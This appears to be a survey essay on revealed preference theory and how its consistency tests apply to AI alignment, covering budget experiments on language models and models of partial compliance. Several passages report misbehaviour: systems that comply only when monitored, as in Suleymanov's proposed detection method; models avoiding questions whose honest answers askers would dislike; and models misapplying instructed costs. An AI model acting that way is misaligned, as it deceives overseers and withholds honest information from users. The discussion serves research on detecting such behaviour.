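The no-regret assumption is weaker than optimal choice, but it still rules out perverse planners and planners that ignore rewards, unless the latter happen to do well. It also rules out people who never overcome a bias, though someone who has settled into a bad habit of ordering one dish may look just like someone who has found her favourite.

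### Several imperfect demonstrators

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) combines evidence from people who each make different mistakes. For each person k, the observer sets a limit εₖ on how far her expected return falls short of the best possible. The observer then keeps every reward function under which everyone stays within their limit. Adding another person can shrink this set but not enlarge it.

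Their two main theorems bound how badly an optimal policy could perform under any reward function left in the set. Both assume that the limits exclude none of the reward functions the observer hopes to recover.

- If some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally and its declared limit is small, the bound is small.
- No demonstrator needs to be near-optimal if, for every seriously wrong reward function, some demonstrator's limit is tight enough to exclude it.

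They tested the second case on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew only one shortcut. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the loss of the optimal policy under the inferred rewards fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With a maximum entropy method, the loss fell only from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method gave high rewards to the mistakes that most demonstrators shared.

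However, a reward function that gives everything the same value always stays in the set. To avoid choosing it, Kim and colleagues pick the reward function that most favours the demonstrators over a baseline policy that the observer assumes is much worse. The observer must also supply the limits. On the paper's scale, a limit of 1 excludes nothing, and a limit that is too small can exclude the true reward function. When the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking performance on other data, but that check also needs some standard of good performance.

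### Normative assumptions

People often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is making a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that their result applies to human observers too, so people who agree must share assumptions they did not learn from behaviour alone. They call these *normative assumptions* and propose giving an AI system a small set of them so that it can infer the rest.

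One possibility is to use evidence about how a person reaches a decision. In one example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a very strong hand, which only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. Bob has been betting confidently. Alice calls his bet instead of folding, so they compare hands. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have judged from his confidence that he holds the winning cards. Both explanations fit the call, even though their reward functions are exact opposites.

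If we could see that her reasoning used the cards and ignored Bob's manner, the first explanation would be much more plausible. But to see that, we would need to know which processes in her brain represent the cards and which represent Bob. We could also watch her play when she knows which cards Bob holds, but to infer her goal from that, we would have to assume that she acts sensibly once she has the facts.

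People disagree about some of these assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite a 1974 experiment by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, in which participants disagreed about which choices between gambles were rational, and some changed their minds after reading an argument for the other side. A designer who relies on people's judgements of their own mistakes must therefore decide whose judgements to use, and whether to ask for them before or after people have heard the arguments.

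The choice of planner and reward function also determines what counts as manipulation. If someone starts buying a product after seeing an advertisement, an observer can conclude that she now wants it, or that the advertisement made her act against what she wants. Even if an assistant has the right pair and maximises her reward function, it can often do better by overriding her choices when she plans imperfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their framework does not yet capture self-determination, so it includes no penalty for taking over.

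## Whether preferences are values

Even if the colleague records the woman's choices for years, they pass every test, and only one ordering of the dishes fits them, he still has to decide whether that ordering describes what she values. Rubinstein and Salant distinguish the *behavioural preferences* that fit a person's choices from her *mental preferences*, her actual attitudes to the options. The two can be exact opposites. In their example, a man knows what makes him happy, but some mental fault or bad rule of thumb leads him to choose whatever makes him least happy. His choices are consistent, as they would be under the planner that always picks the worst option.

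Some economists and philosophers reply that economics has no use for mental preferences, so the ordering cannot misdescribe them.

### Preferences as patterns in choice

On the behavioural view, saying that the woman prefers burritos to pasta means only that she would choose a burrito in certain circumstances when pasta is available. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, distinguishes this view from two other things also called "revealed preference theory": the research programme that produced the tests and theorems, and the thesis that economists should use no evidence except choices. An economist can use the tests while rejecting both the thesis and the behavioural view.

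The behavioural view concerns "preference" only as a technical term. An economist who holds the view can still tell a waiter that she prefers red wine and mean something about her state of mind. Christopher Clarke, one of the view's recent defenders, argues that if the term is technical, its everyday meaning is no objection to the view.

Johanna Thoma defends the view partly because it lets economists stay neutral about how people decide. Their theory can apply both to someone who deliberates and to someone who acts from habit, and it still holds if a psychological theory turns out to be wrong. She also argues that ordinary desires are too coarse to be the preferences in economists' models. In an example that Beck discusses, a woman drinks coffee one day because she likes the taste, and tea the next day to stay calm before an important meeting. To fit both choices into one ordering, an economist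 has to rank options such as "coffee on a day without an important meeting", but people rarely form attitudes to anything so specific.

Beck replies in the philosophy journal *Ergo* that a preference can be a mental state without being a conscious desire. On his account, a preference is whatever plays a certain causal role in producing choices. The whole mechanism that leads the woman to choose coffee on most days and tea before meetings can play that role, and economists can still leave its details to psychologists.

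A preference ordering can be read as a description of someone's choices or as a claim about what produces them, and a limited record can fit the ordering even when the second reading is false. Suppose a woman chooses coffee on days without meetings and tea on days with them. If an observer sees her only on days without meetings, an ordering with coffee above tea describes every choice the observer saw. But it is false as a claim about what produces her choices, and it will wrongly predict coffee on the day of her next meeting.

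### Choices made on false beliefs

The best-known objection to the behavioural view is that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* (Hausman, 2023) illustrates this with *Romeo and Juliet*. Romeo takes poison because he believes Juliet is dead, but she has only drunk a potion that imitates death, and he could have eloped with her. If choices define preferences, Romeo prefers death to eloping with Juliet, when in fact he would rather elope.

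A defender could say that Romeo does prefer death in the technical sense, and that he will never make a later choice that conflicts with this one. Hausman replies that economists may define a term as they like, but only if they then use it that way, and they also appeal to preferences between outcomes that people never choose between. When Donald Trump won the presidency, shares in private prisons soared because Hillary Clinton had proposed closing them. Economists explain this by citing investors' beliefs and their preference for higher returns, but no investor ever gets to choose between a high return and a low one. Game theory also relies on such preferences. In *Pride and Prejudice*, whether Darcy should propose to Elizabeth depends on how he ranks her acceptance and her refusal, and he cannot choose between those either.

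Thoma (*In defence of revealed preference theory*, 2020) accepts that beliefs matter but puts them into the description of the options. Romeo thought he was choosing between death and life without Juliet, so his choice reveals a preference between those two. According to Beck, Thoma's rule is that an economist should include a feature in the description whenever the person's choice depends on whether they believe it is present.

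Beck asks why those features matter and others don't. The obvious answer is that the person cares about those and not the others. An economist who follows the rule therefore needs the information about motives that the behavioural view was meant to avoid. This objection is strong when the observer has only a record of choices, because the observer cannot tell from it how the person would have responded to features that never varied.

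Another objection is that a choice cannot cause itself. If preferences are choices, then "she chose the falafel because she preferred it" means only that she chose it because she chose it. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, rejects the account of explanation behind this objection. She argues that revealed preference theorists should adopt a unificationist account, which says that a theory explains facts by showing that many of them fit a few patterns.

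Beck takes preferences to be underlying states that produce choices. Others have suggested that one choice can cause another. Beck tests this idea with the independence axiom, under which someone who prefers coffee to tea also prefers a coin toss for coffee to a coin toss for tea. Suppose we could make her take the tea without changing anything else about her. If her first choice caused her second, she should now pick the coin toss for tea. But whatever led her to prefer coffee would be unchanged, so she would still pick the coin toss for coffee. It is more plausible that one underlying state produces both choices.

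The difference also affects what counts as evidence. In an example Beck takes from Francesco Guala, neither Tony nor Vince contributes to a neighbourhood Christmas fair. Tony expects nobody else to give money and is sorry that the fair won't happen. Vince hates Christmas fairs. They make the same choice, but Tony's regret is a sign that he would contribute if he expected others to. An assistant that persuaded the neighbours to give would please Tony and annoy Vince, but it could not tell the two men apart by looking only at whether they had donated so far.

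Even if the behavioural view is right about economics, it does not follow that a preference ordering describes a person's values. Someone who uses "preference" to mean a pattern in choices still needs a reason to think that continuing the pattern would be good for the person choosing.

### Commitment

People also choose things they do not expect to benefit them. Amartya Sen's 1977 article "Rational Fools" distinguishes two ways in which concern for others affects choice. With *sympathy*, another person's suffering makes you feel worse, so helping also benefits you. With *commitment*, you act because you think you should, even though you expect that another choice would leave you better off.

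Sen tells a story about two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy invites the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. When the first boy complains, the second asks which apple he would have taken. The first says the smaller one, and the second replies that he has no reason to complain, since that is the one he got. The reply is fair if the first boy would have taken the small apple out of sympathy, because he would then have enjoyed the other's pleasure. But if he would have taken it out of politeness, he has lost something, even though his choice would have been the same.

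Hausman avoids the conflict between preference and commitment by defining a preference to include everything that influences a choice except beliefs and constraints. If the woman takes pasta because she has promised her daughter to give up meat for a month, then she prefers the pasta, all things considered. The definition is reasonable, but it weakens the link between preferences and welfare, because she may prefer the pasta without enjoying it more or wanting it after the month is over. An assistant designed to make her lunches as enjoyable as possible would break her promise, while one that followed her ranking might still be ordering pasta a year later.

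### When choices conflict

An inconsistent chooser has no single ordering to interpret. Chambers and Hayashi (2008), in *Choice and individual welfare*, imagine buying a present for a friend who chooses x from {x, y} but y from {x, y, z}. The direct comparison favours x, but y was chosen from a larger menu. They argue that any ranking of the two requires a value judgement from outside the data. In one version of their method, an option's score is a weighted sum of how often the person chooses it from each menu. The analyst must supply the weights, which express a prior view of how much each choice should count.

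Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, would leave x and y unranked. They do not try to recover preferences hidden behind the choices. In their view, choices can guide policy simply because the person made them. Their criterion counts x as better than y if she never chooses y when x is available:

x P* y if y is not in C(A) for any menu A that contains both x and y.

If her choices also vary with circumstances such as the time of day or how someone presents the options, the condition must hold in every circumstance.

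Applied to the lunches from Monday to Thursday, the criterion gives two rankings:

| Pair | What she did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Burrito and pasta | Never took pasta when there was a burrito | Burrito is better |
| Pasta and sushi | Never took sushi when there was pasta | Pasta is better |
| Burrito and sushi | Took the burrito on Wednesday and the sushi on Thursday | Unranked |

Bernheim and Rangel use a record with this structure to show that the relation need not be transitive. The relation can still guide a decision. When all three dishes are available, the burrito is the only dish that no other beats. When only the burrito and sushi are available, neither beats the other, so both are acceptable even though she took the sushi.

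The relation cannot contain a cycle if the observer has seen a choice from every finite menu. If burrito beat pasta, pasta beat sushi, and sushi beat burrito, she could not have taken any of the three when all were on the counter, because one of the others would beat it. But she did take one. The same argument rules out a cycle of any length, using the menu of all the options in the cycle.

Bernheim and Rangel also prove that any criterion that ranks more pairs than theirs must sometimes overrule the chooser. If a criterion places x above y and theirs does not, she must have chosen y at least once when x was available, so the criterion implies that she should have chosen differently.

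A relation that never overrules her may rank very little. In the year when the same three dishes were on the counter every day, she took each at least once, so the criterion ranks none of them above another. Rubinstein and Salant (2012), in *Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioural Data Sets*, object that the relation gets coarser as the data grow. A single odd lunch can permanently remove a ranking. If choosers are noisy, more observation will eventually leave an assistant with no guidance.

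### Excluding mistakes

A more serious objection is that the criterion treats mistakes as evidence. It can then give the wrong ranking as well as none, as it did for the shopper who saw only the first aisle of the supermarket. Rubinstein and Salant give another example, in which someone ranks four options on two occasions:

- first c, b, a, d;
- then d, b, a, c.

Both rankings place b above a, so the criterion counts b as better. Now suppose an observer has reason to think that whenever she mistakenly reverses two options, she also reverses everything between them. Only two true rankings could then have produced both reports, namely c, a, b, d and d, a, b, c. Both of these place a above b. In each case, one report swaps a and b, and the other reverses the whole ranking.

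Bernheim and Rangel reply that an observer should first exclude choices in which the person misunderstood her options. They mention American visitors to Britain who look only to the left before stepping into the road, although they know the traffic comes from the right. Nobody would conclude that these visitors want to be hit by a car. For the same reason, an observer would exclude Romeo's choice. The evidence for excluding a choice can come from brain research, a test of what the person knew, or her own statement that she overlooked something. On this account, a *mistake* is a choice that the observer excludes for such a reason and that conflicts with the remaining choices.

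Excluding choices can add rankings but never remove them. If the colleague learns that a pillar hid the burritos on Thursday, he can drop that day, and the burrito then ranks above the sushi. But exclusion can also bring back cycles. If he drops Wednesday instead, he has no observed choice from the full counter, and the choices on the remaining three days form a cycle.

Asking the person which choices to exclude does not always settle the question. Suppose someone plans on Monday to skip dessert on Tuesday, but then orders it. If the observer asks her on Monday which decision should count, her answer is another choice made in advance, with no more authority than her original plan. Bernheim and Rangel conclude that a choice between choices only adds to the data.

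Bernheim has since revised parts of this defence. He distinguishes judgements about outcomes that people care about for their own sake from judgements about how to reach them. In his view, behavioural economists have found errors only in the second kind, so they have no grounds for overriding a choice made with a correct understanding of its consequences. He also doubts that people have a complete set of preferences in advance. He thinks they weigh the considerations when they have to choose, and that the context can change the weights. Some choices may therefore still conflict after an observer has removed every error. If someone values an object at anywhere from $3 to $5 depending on how the question is framed, Bernheim would conclude only that it is worth between $3 and $5 to her.

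His position therefore differs from the one Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden criticise in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. They object to the common practice of treating departures from rational choice as mistakes and trying to reconstruct the underlying preferences. In a separate paper on welfare economics, Thoma (2020) argues that Bernheim and Rangel's framework withstands Sugden's criticism, provided that economists rethink why they defer to choices.

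### Preferences as the target of AI alignment

AI alignment is the project of making AI systems act reliably in accordance with people's values. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that most work in the field gives preferences too large a role. They attribute four claims to what they call the *preferentist* approach:

- People act approximately so as to satisfy their preferences, which a utility or reward function can represent.
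- Rational agents maximise expected utility, and developers should design and analyse AI systems by this standard.
- To align a system with one person, developers should make it satisfy her preferences as far as possible.
- To align it with many people, they should make it satisfy their combined preferences.

People depart from the best choice in systematic ways, which Boltzmann models treat as random noise. They may also hold values that they cannot measure on one scale, and a single reward number hides this. Most fundamentally, people construct their preferences from reasons. Someone might refuse a job because taking it would be disloyal. A score that ranks the job below her present one records the result but leaves out the loyalty, which would also affect many choices unrelated to jobs.

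They object to the second claim because an agent can be rational without maximising expected utility, and because expected utility theory does not distinguish acceptable preferences from unacceptable ones. A person who wants to hurt others can satisfy its axioms. The third claim becomes unclear when a person's preferences change or differ between contexts, because developers have to decide which ones to satisfy. The fourth claim is also open to objection, because combining everyone's preferences may not reflect their welfare or produce something they would accept.

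Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that developers align each system with standards suited to its social role, and that everyone with a stake in the system negotiate those standards. A general-purpose assistant, for example, should meet the standards of a good assistant. Suppose the woman's office uses an AI system to order the team's lunch. Under this proposal, its designers would ask what a good caterer should do for the people it feeds, such as check for allergies and avoid serving one person's favourite every day. They would not start by estimating a reward function for each employee and adding up the functions.

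Defenders of preference-based methods could reply that many of these objections call for better models of preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves suggest partial orderings for values that people cannot compare, and models of choice that allow for limited time and attention. They also accept reward learning for narrow tasks in which people are willing to put their values on one scale. Better models deal well with the complaint about Boltzmann noise, but they do less to show which preferences a system should satisfy when a person's preferences conflict.

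Defenders can also ask where the standards come from. People who negotiate the duties of an office caterer will have different preferences, and someone must decide who takes part and what happens if they disagree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour procedures based on agreement, in which people judge the rules for one role instead of pooling all their preferences. That is a smaller problem, but it still requires combining conflicting views. Standards can also be paternalistic. If a good assistant should encourage healthy eating, it may overrule a woman who understands exactly how burritos affect her, and Bernheim would see no objective basis for overruling her.

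The broadest answer uses Hausman's definition, under which preferences include everything that influences a person's choices, such as her promises, her loyalties and her views on how an assistant should treat her. A system that satisfied those preferences might behave much as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want. But a record of her lunches can reveal a smaller share of her preferences when they are defined this broadly. The system's developers would probably have to ask her what she thinks an assistant owes her.

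## Checking an AI system's choices against human preferences

Suppose the woman lets an AI system order her lunch. Her colleague can test the system's orders for consistency, as he tested hers. If they fit a preference ordering, he still has to find out whether it is her ordering, because a system that always ordered the dish she likes least would also pass every consistency test.

### Budget experiments on language models

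In 2023, Yiting Chen and others gave GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, budgets to divide in four tasks about risk, delayed payments, food, and sharing money. They measured the consistency of its choices with the CCEI, an index that equals 1 when budgets don't have to be shrunk to remove contradictions. According to Andrews, the model's average CCEI exceeded 0.997 in each task. People score lower in comparable experiments.

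In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) gave two of these tasks to four newer models. In each run, a model made 25 decisions about how to divide 100 points between two accounts with different exchange rates. In the risk task, only one account paid out, and each was equally likely to be chosen. In the sharing task, one account belonged to someone else. The table shows average CCEI scores over 100 runs, along with the range of averages from human experiments.

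| | Risk | Sharing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.980 | 0.994 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.953 | 0.968 |
| People | 0.881–0.980 | 0.860–0.967 |

Simulated random choosers scored significantly lower than all four models, so the test had enough power to detect random behaviour. But, as with people, simple rules can also produce a perfect score. Always putting all the points in the account with the better exchange rate gives a CCEI of 1, and so does always splitting them equally, even though the two rules imply very different attitudes to risk.

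The scores of the two smaller models, Qwen and Llama, depended on how the researchers asked the questions. When all 25 decisions came in a single prompt, Qwen's score for risk fell from 0.980 to 0.739, and Llama's score for sharing fell from 0.968 to 0.756. Their scores also fell when they had to pick from a list of 21 allocations. The larger models scored almost the same in every format, so the low scores probably come more from difficulty with the format than from unstable preferences.

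Asking the models to play a role, such as a mathematician, had no significant effect on their CCEI. But in separate games about sharing, cooperation and risk, roles significantly changed the models' decisions in 36% of comparisons. A role may therefore change what a model prefers without changing how consistent its choices are. This may not hold for every model. Andrews cites a 2025 study by Wen in which expert roles substantially reduced compliance with GARP.

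### Choosing tasks and performing them

The budget experiments used imaginary money. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) instead had 20 language models start the tasks they chose. The models chose between shorter and longer versions of a task, between questions to answer, and between pieces of professional work.

The researchers measured consistency by calculating the probability that choices among three randomly selected items form a cycle. Tossing a coin for each pair would produce a cycle 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns are cycles. More capable models produced fewer cycles and had stronger preferences.

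Several models also favoured an option because of its position in the prompt. The researchers corrected for this when they used scores from a Bradley–Terry model to measure the strength of preferences. Such scores can never form a cycle, so a measure of cycles has to use the choices themselves. Some of the cycles may therefore come from the order of the options.

Users would not welcome some of the preferences the experiments found. All 20 models tended to avoid questions whose honest answer the asker would not want to hear. At the average effect size across models, a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about one time in seven. A model could have this preference without ever choosing in a cycle.

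A model's stated principles are not a reliable guide to its choices. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) asked models about general principles and then gave them specific cases. On average, the share of answers that followed a given principle differed between the general questions and the specific cases by 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues object that the specific cases were hypothetical too.

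A model can also depart from a principle it has stated without violating a preference ordering. In one example, a model is asked whether it is acceptable in general to sacrifice one life to save five, and later whether a car should swerve to avoid five people if it would hit two others. A model that accepts one death but not two can still have an ordering, in which swerving into one person ranks above hitting the five, and hitting the five ranks above swerving into two.

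### Penalising inconsistency in training

Andrews proposes using consistency tests to train AI systems as well as to evaluate them. A developer would give a model a role and a series of budgets, calculate the CCEI of its choices, and train it to reduce a penalty of 1 − CCEI. The rice and lentil shopper with a CCEI of 2/3 would receive a penalty of 1/3. The developer needs no human ratings or correct answers, and can easily generate new budgets.

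Andrews describes a similar penalty for inconsistent beliefs. Suppose a model assigns a 60% probability to rain tomorrow and 60% to no rain. Someone could sell the model one ticket that pays 50p if it rains and another that pays 50p if it doesn't. By the model's probabilities, each ticket is worth 30p, so the seller collects 60p and pays out 50p whatever the weather. The penalty is the largest profit that someone could guarantee with tickets whose payouts add up to £1, which here is 10p. A theorem by Bruno de Finetti shows that this profit is zero exactly when the model's probabilities are consistent.

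Andrews suggests that GARP may constrain a model more in richer settings than in the two-good tasks used with GPT-3.5. But Crawford and Tian found that adding goods alone makes GARP easier to satisfy, so a developer who wants a demanding test should add many more budgets along with any extra goods.

Andrews warns that a consistent model can still have terrible goals. By Afriat's theorem, a model that satisfies GARP maximises some utility function, but the theorem places almost no limit on which one. Training could remove the lunch system's penalty by teaching it to spend every budget entirely on sushi. Andrews therefore recommends these penalties only alongside other training signals.

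Penalizing a system for inconsistent choices could even make it less faithful to its user. The woman's choices from Monday to Thursday don't fit any preference ordering without ties. A system that copied them exactly would fail a test that ruled out ties, and training it to pass would make it choose differently from her on at least one menu.

### Whose preferences does the system follow?

One way to compare a system with a person is to fit the same model of choice to both. *XChoice* (2026) does this for how people and language models allocate time, then compares the weight each gives to different considerations. *Implementing Rational Choice Functions with LLMs and Measuring their Alignment* (2025) scores language models against users' preferences, including ties, and reports that the results depend heavily on the model and the prompt.

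A system may also follow its user only some of the time. Suleymanov (2026), in *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, represents this with the *Luce Alignment Model*. With probability α, the system chooses as the person would, and otherwise it follows preferences of its own. Both sets of preferences follow Luce's model, in which each option has a weight. If u gives the person's weights and v the system's, the probability that the system chooses x from menu S is

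α u(x)/u(S) + (1 − α) v(x)/v(S),

where u(S) and v(S) are the total weights of the options in S.

Suleymanov calls α *compliance* and the similarity of u and v *alignment*. If the two sets of weights are proportional, the system chooses as the person would at any level of compliance. If they are very different, the system can still match her choices perfectly when α is 1, but a small fall in compliance could harm her a lot.

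Suppose the woman's weights for burrito, pasta and sushi are 3, 2 and 1, the system's own weights are 1, 2 and 3, and α is 1/2. Suleymanov uses these proportions in an example. They give the following probabilities:

| | Burrito from all three | Pasta from all three | Burrito from burrito and pasta | Pasta from burrito and pasta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The woman | 1/2 | 1/3 | 3/5 | 2/5 |
| The system's own preferences | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
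| The system's orders | 1/3 | 1/3 | 7/15 | 8/15 |

The system orders burritos and pasta equally often from the full menu, but it orders pasta slightly more often than burritos when there is no sushi. Under Luce's model, removing sushi should not change the ratio of pasta orders to burrito orders, so no single set of weights explains the system's choices.

An observer who knows the woman's probabilities can use this change to calculate α:

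1. Cross-multiply the system's probabilities for the two menus: 1/3 × 8/15 − 1/3 × 7/15 = 1/45.
2. Repeat the calculation with the woman's probabilities for the smaller menu, then with her probabilities for the full menu instead, and add the results: (1/3 × 2/5 − 1/3 × 3/5) + (1/2 × 8/15 − 1/3 × 7/15) = 2/45.
3. Divide the first number by the second, which gives α = 1/2.

The calculation works because cross-multiplying probabilities that come from the same set of weights gives zero, so only terms that combine the woman's preferences with the system's remain. These terms have a factor of α(1 − α) in step 1 and 1 − α in step 2, so dividing leaves α. The observer can then subtract the woman's share from the system's orders to recover the system's own preferences.

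What an observer can learn depends on whether they see the person's choices too.

| What the observer sees | What the model identifies |
|---|---|
| Both sets of choices, and they differ | Compliance and both sets of weights, up to scale |
| Both sets of choices, and they are the same | Only the person's weights |
| Only the system's choices, which violate Luce's model | With at least four options, both sets of weights and compliance, except for which set belongs to whom |
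| Only the system's choices, which fit Luce's model | One set of weights, which may be the person's, the system's or both |

The third row holds for almost all possible weights and values of α. A system that follows the woman three-quarters of the time looks the same to the observer as one that follows its user a quarter of the time, if the second system has the woman's preferences and its user has the first system's. The observer can measure how far the two sets of preferences differ, but not which set is hers. Assuming that compliance is above one half, or that it is below, would settle this, and a sample of her own choices could too.

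Suleymanov suggests comparing compliance in a monitored test with compliance in ordinary use, to detect systems that follow their users only when someone is watching. This would require a lot of data. In the lunch example, burritos make up 50% of the burrito and pasta orders from the full menu and 47% of those from the smaller one. An observer would need roughly 2,000 orders from each menu to be fairly confident that these shares differ.

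The method also assumes that Luce's model is correct. A system that treats burritos in different wrappers as the same dish violates the model even if it has only one set of preferences. An observer who sees only the system's food orders could mistake this violation for a conflict between the system and its user.

### When the system misreads the menu

Suleymanov assumes that the system correctly identifies the available options. In *Choice via AI*, Christopher Kops and Elias Tsakas study a system that may misidentify them. It ranks options without ties and chooses the highest-ranked one in I(S), its interpretation of the menu S. I(S) may omit options that are on the menu or include options that aren't. For example, someone might ask for the most interesting economics paper on a subject and receive one from a political science journal.

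Kops and Tsakas make one assumption about these misreadings. Adding options to a menu never removes anything from the system's interpretation:

if S ⊆ T, then I(S) ⊆ I(T).

Suppose the system recommends y from one menu and x from a larger menu that includes every option in the first. Because its interpretation of the smaller menu included y, its interpretation of the larger one did too, so it must rank x above y. If the observer sees a recommendation from every menu, including those with a single option, the model fits if and only if these comparisons contain no cycle. Kops and Tsakas call this condition *No Shifted Cycles*.

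Passing the test does not identify the system's ranking. Suppose the lunch system orders as follows:

| On the counter | What the system orders |
|---|---|
| burrito | burrito |
| pasta | pasta |
| sushi | pasta |
| burrito, pasta | burrito |
| pasta, sushi | pasta |
| burrito, sushi | burrito |
| burrito, pasta, sushi | burrito |

These orders establish only that the system ranks burrito above pasta. Sushi could come first, second or last, because the system may never recognise it. If the woman ranks burrito first, pasta second and sushi third, the system orders her favourite of the available dishes whenever there are at least two. But if the system ranks sushi first, an update that taught it to recognise sushi would make it order sushi whenever sushi was available. The only warning before the update is that it orders pasta when the counter has only sushi.

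A stronger assumption makes the ranking identifiable. The assumption is that the system's interpretation of one menu contains its interpretation of another only when the first menu contains the second. Kops and Tsakas prove that the system can then make only one kind of mistake, consistently relabelling the options, for example by always mistaking burritos for sushi and sushi for burritos. An observer can infer both the relabelling and the ranking from the system's recommendations, although it may still order the wrong dish. If interpreting an already interpreted menu also changes nothing, the system must read every menu correctly, and its choices fit the model exactly when they satisfy the weak axiom of revealed preference (WARP).

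The system's choices reveal nothing about its ranking if we check only that it always recommends something on the menu and place no other restriction on how it reads menus. It may have considered only the option it recommended.

### Mistaken beliefs and misplaced priorities

An AI system that correctly identifies the available options can still make a bad choice because it is wrong about what will happen. Suppose a patient considers a missed illness ten times as bad as a false alarm. She would want a diagnosis of illness whenever the probability that she is ill is above 1/11, or about 9%. The system sees symptoms that imply a probability of 20% and concludes that she is healthy.

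If the system estimates the probability of illness at only 5%, its estimate is wrong, but it may weigh a missed illness against a false alarm as she does. If it estimates the probability at 20%, it must treat a missed illness as at most four times as bad as a false alarm. Correcting its estimate would help only in the first case.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, try to separate these explanations by asking models for a probability and a decision in separate prompts. In cases involving heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying infants, the models could diagnose an illness, rule it out or defer the decision. For each model, the researchers used a logit model to estimate the relative weights on a false alarm, a missed illness and a deferral that best explained its decisions, given the probabilities it reported.

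They then checked how often the model's decision was the best one under those costs and probabilities. They repeated the check with the costs the model said it used, and with new estimates from decisions the model made after they gave it the true probability.

| Model | Costs it reported | Costs estimated from its decisions | Costs estimated after supplying the true probability |
|---|---|---|---|
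| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 89.8% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 99.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 90.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 98.8% |

The costs estimated from each model's decisions described its behaviour better than its own account did. But some of the agreement in the middle column is uninformative, because in some settings the models deferred almost every time. A deferral cost near zero explains that behaviour well but shows little about how a model weighs a missed illness against a false alarm.

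The researchers also told the models which costs to use. The estimated costs usually moved in the right direction, but often by too little or too much. They moved in the wrong direction in 12.5% of settings for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning. The method still helped predict which instructions would improve decisions. The improvement expected under full compliance had a correlation of 0.56 with the actual improvement. The correlation rose to 0.91 when the researchers instead calculated the expected improvement from the costs the models had adopted.

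Giving the models true probabilities had a less predictable effect. If the probabilities had corrected only the models' beliefs, the researchers could have predicted the improvement while holding the estimated costs fixed, but predictions made that way had a correlation of −0.26 with the actual results. When the researchers re-estimated the costs from the new decisions, the correlation rose to 0.75. With a probability in the prompt, the models deferred less, as if deferring had become more costly.

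This makes it harder to interpret the costs as stable preferences. The method also assumes that a model acts on the probability it reports. Yamin and colleagues found that random errors of about 10% in the reported probabilities changed the main cost estimates by at most 2.5%, and that different ways of asking gave similar results. Random error is therefore an unlikely explanation, but a model that consistently reported one probability and acted on another could still appear to have the wrong priorities.
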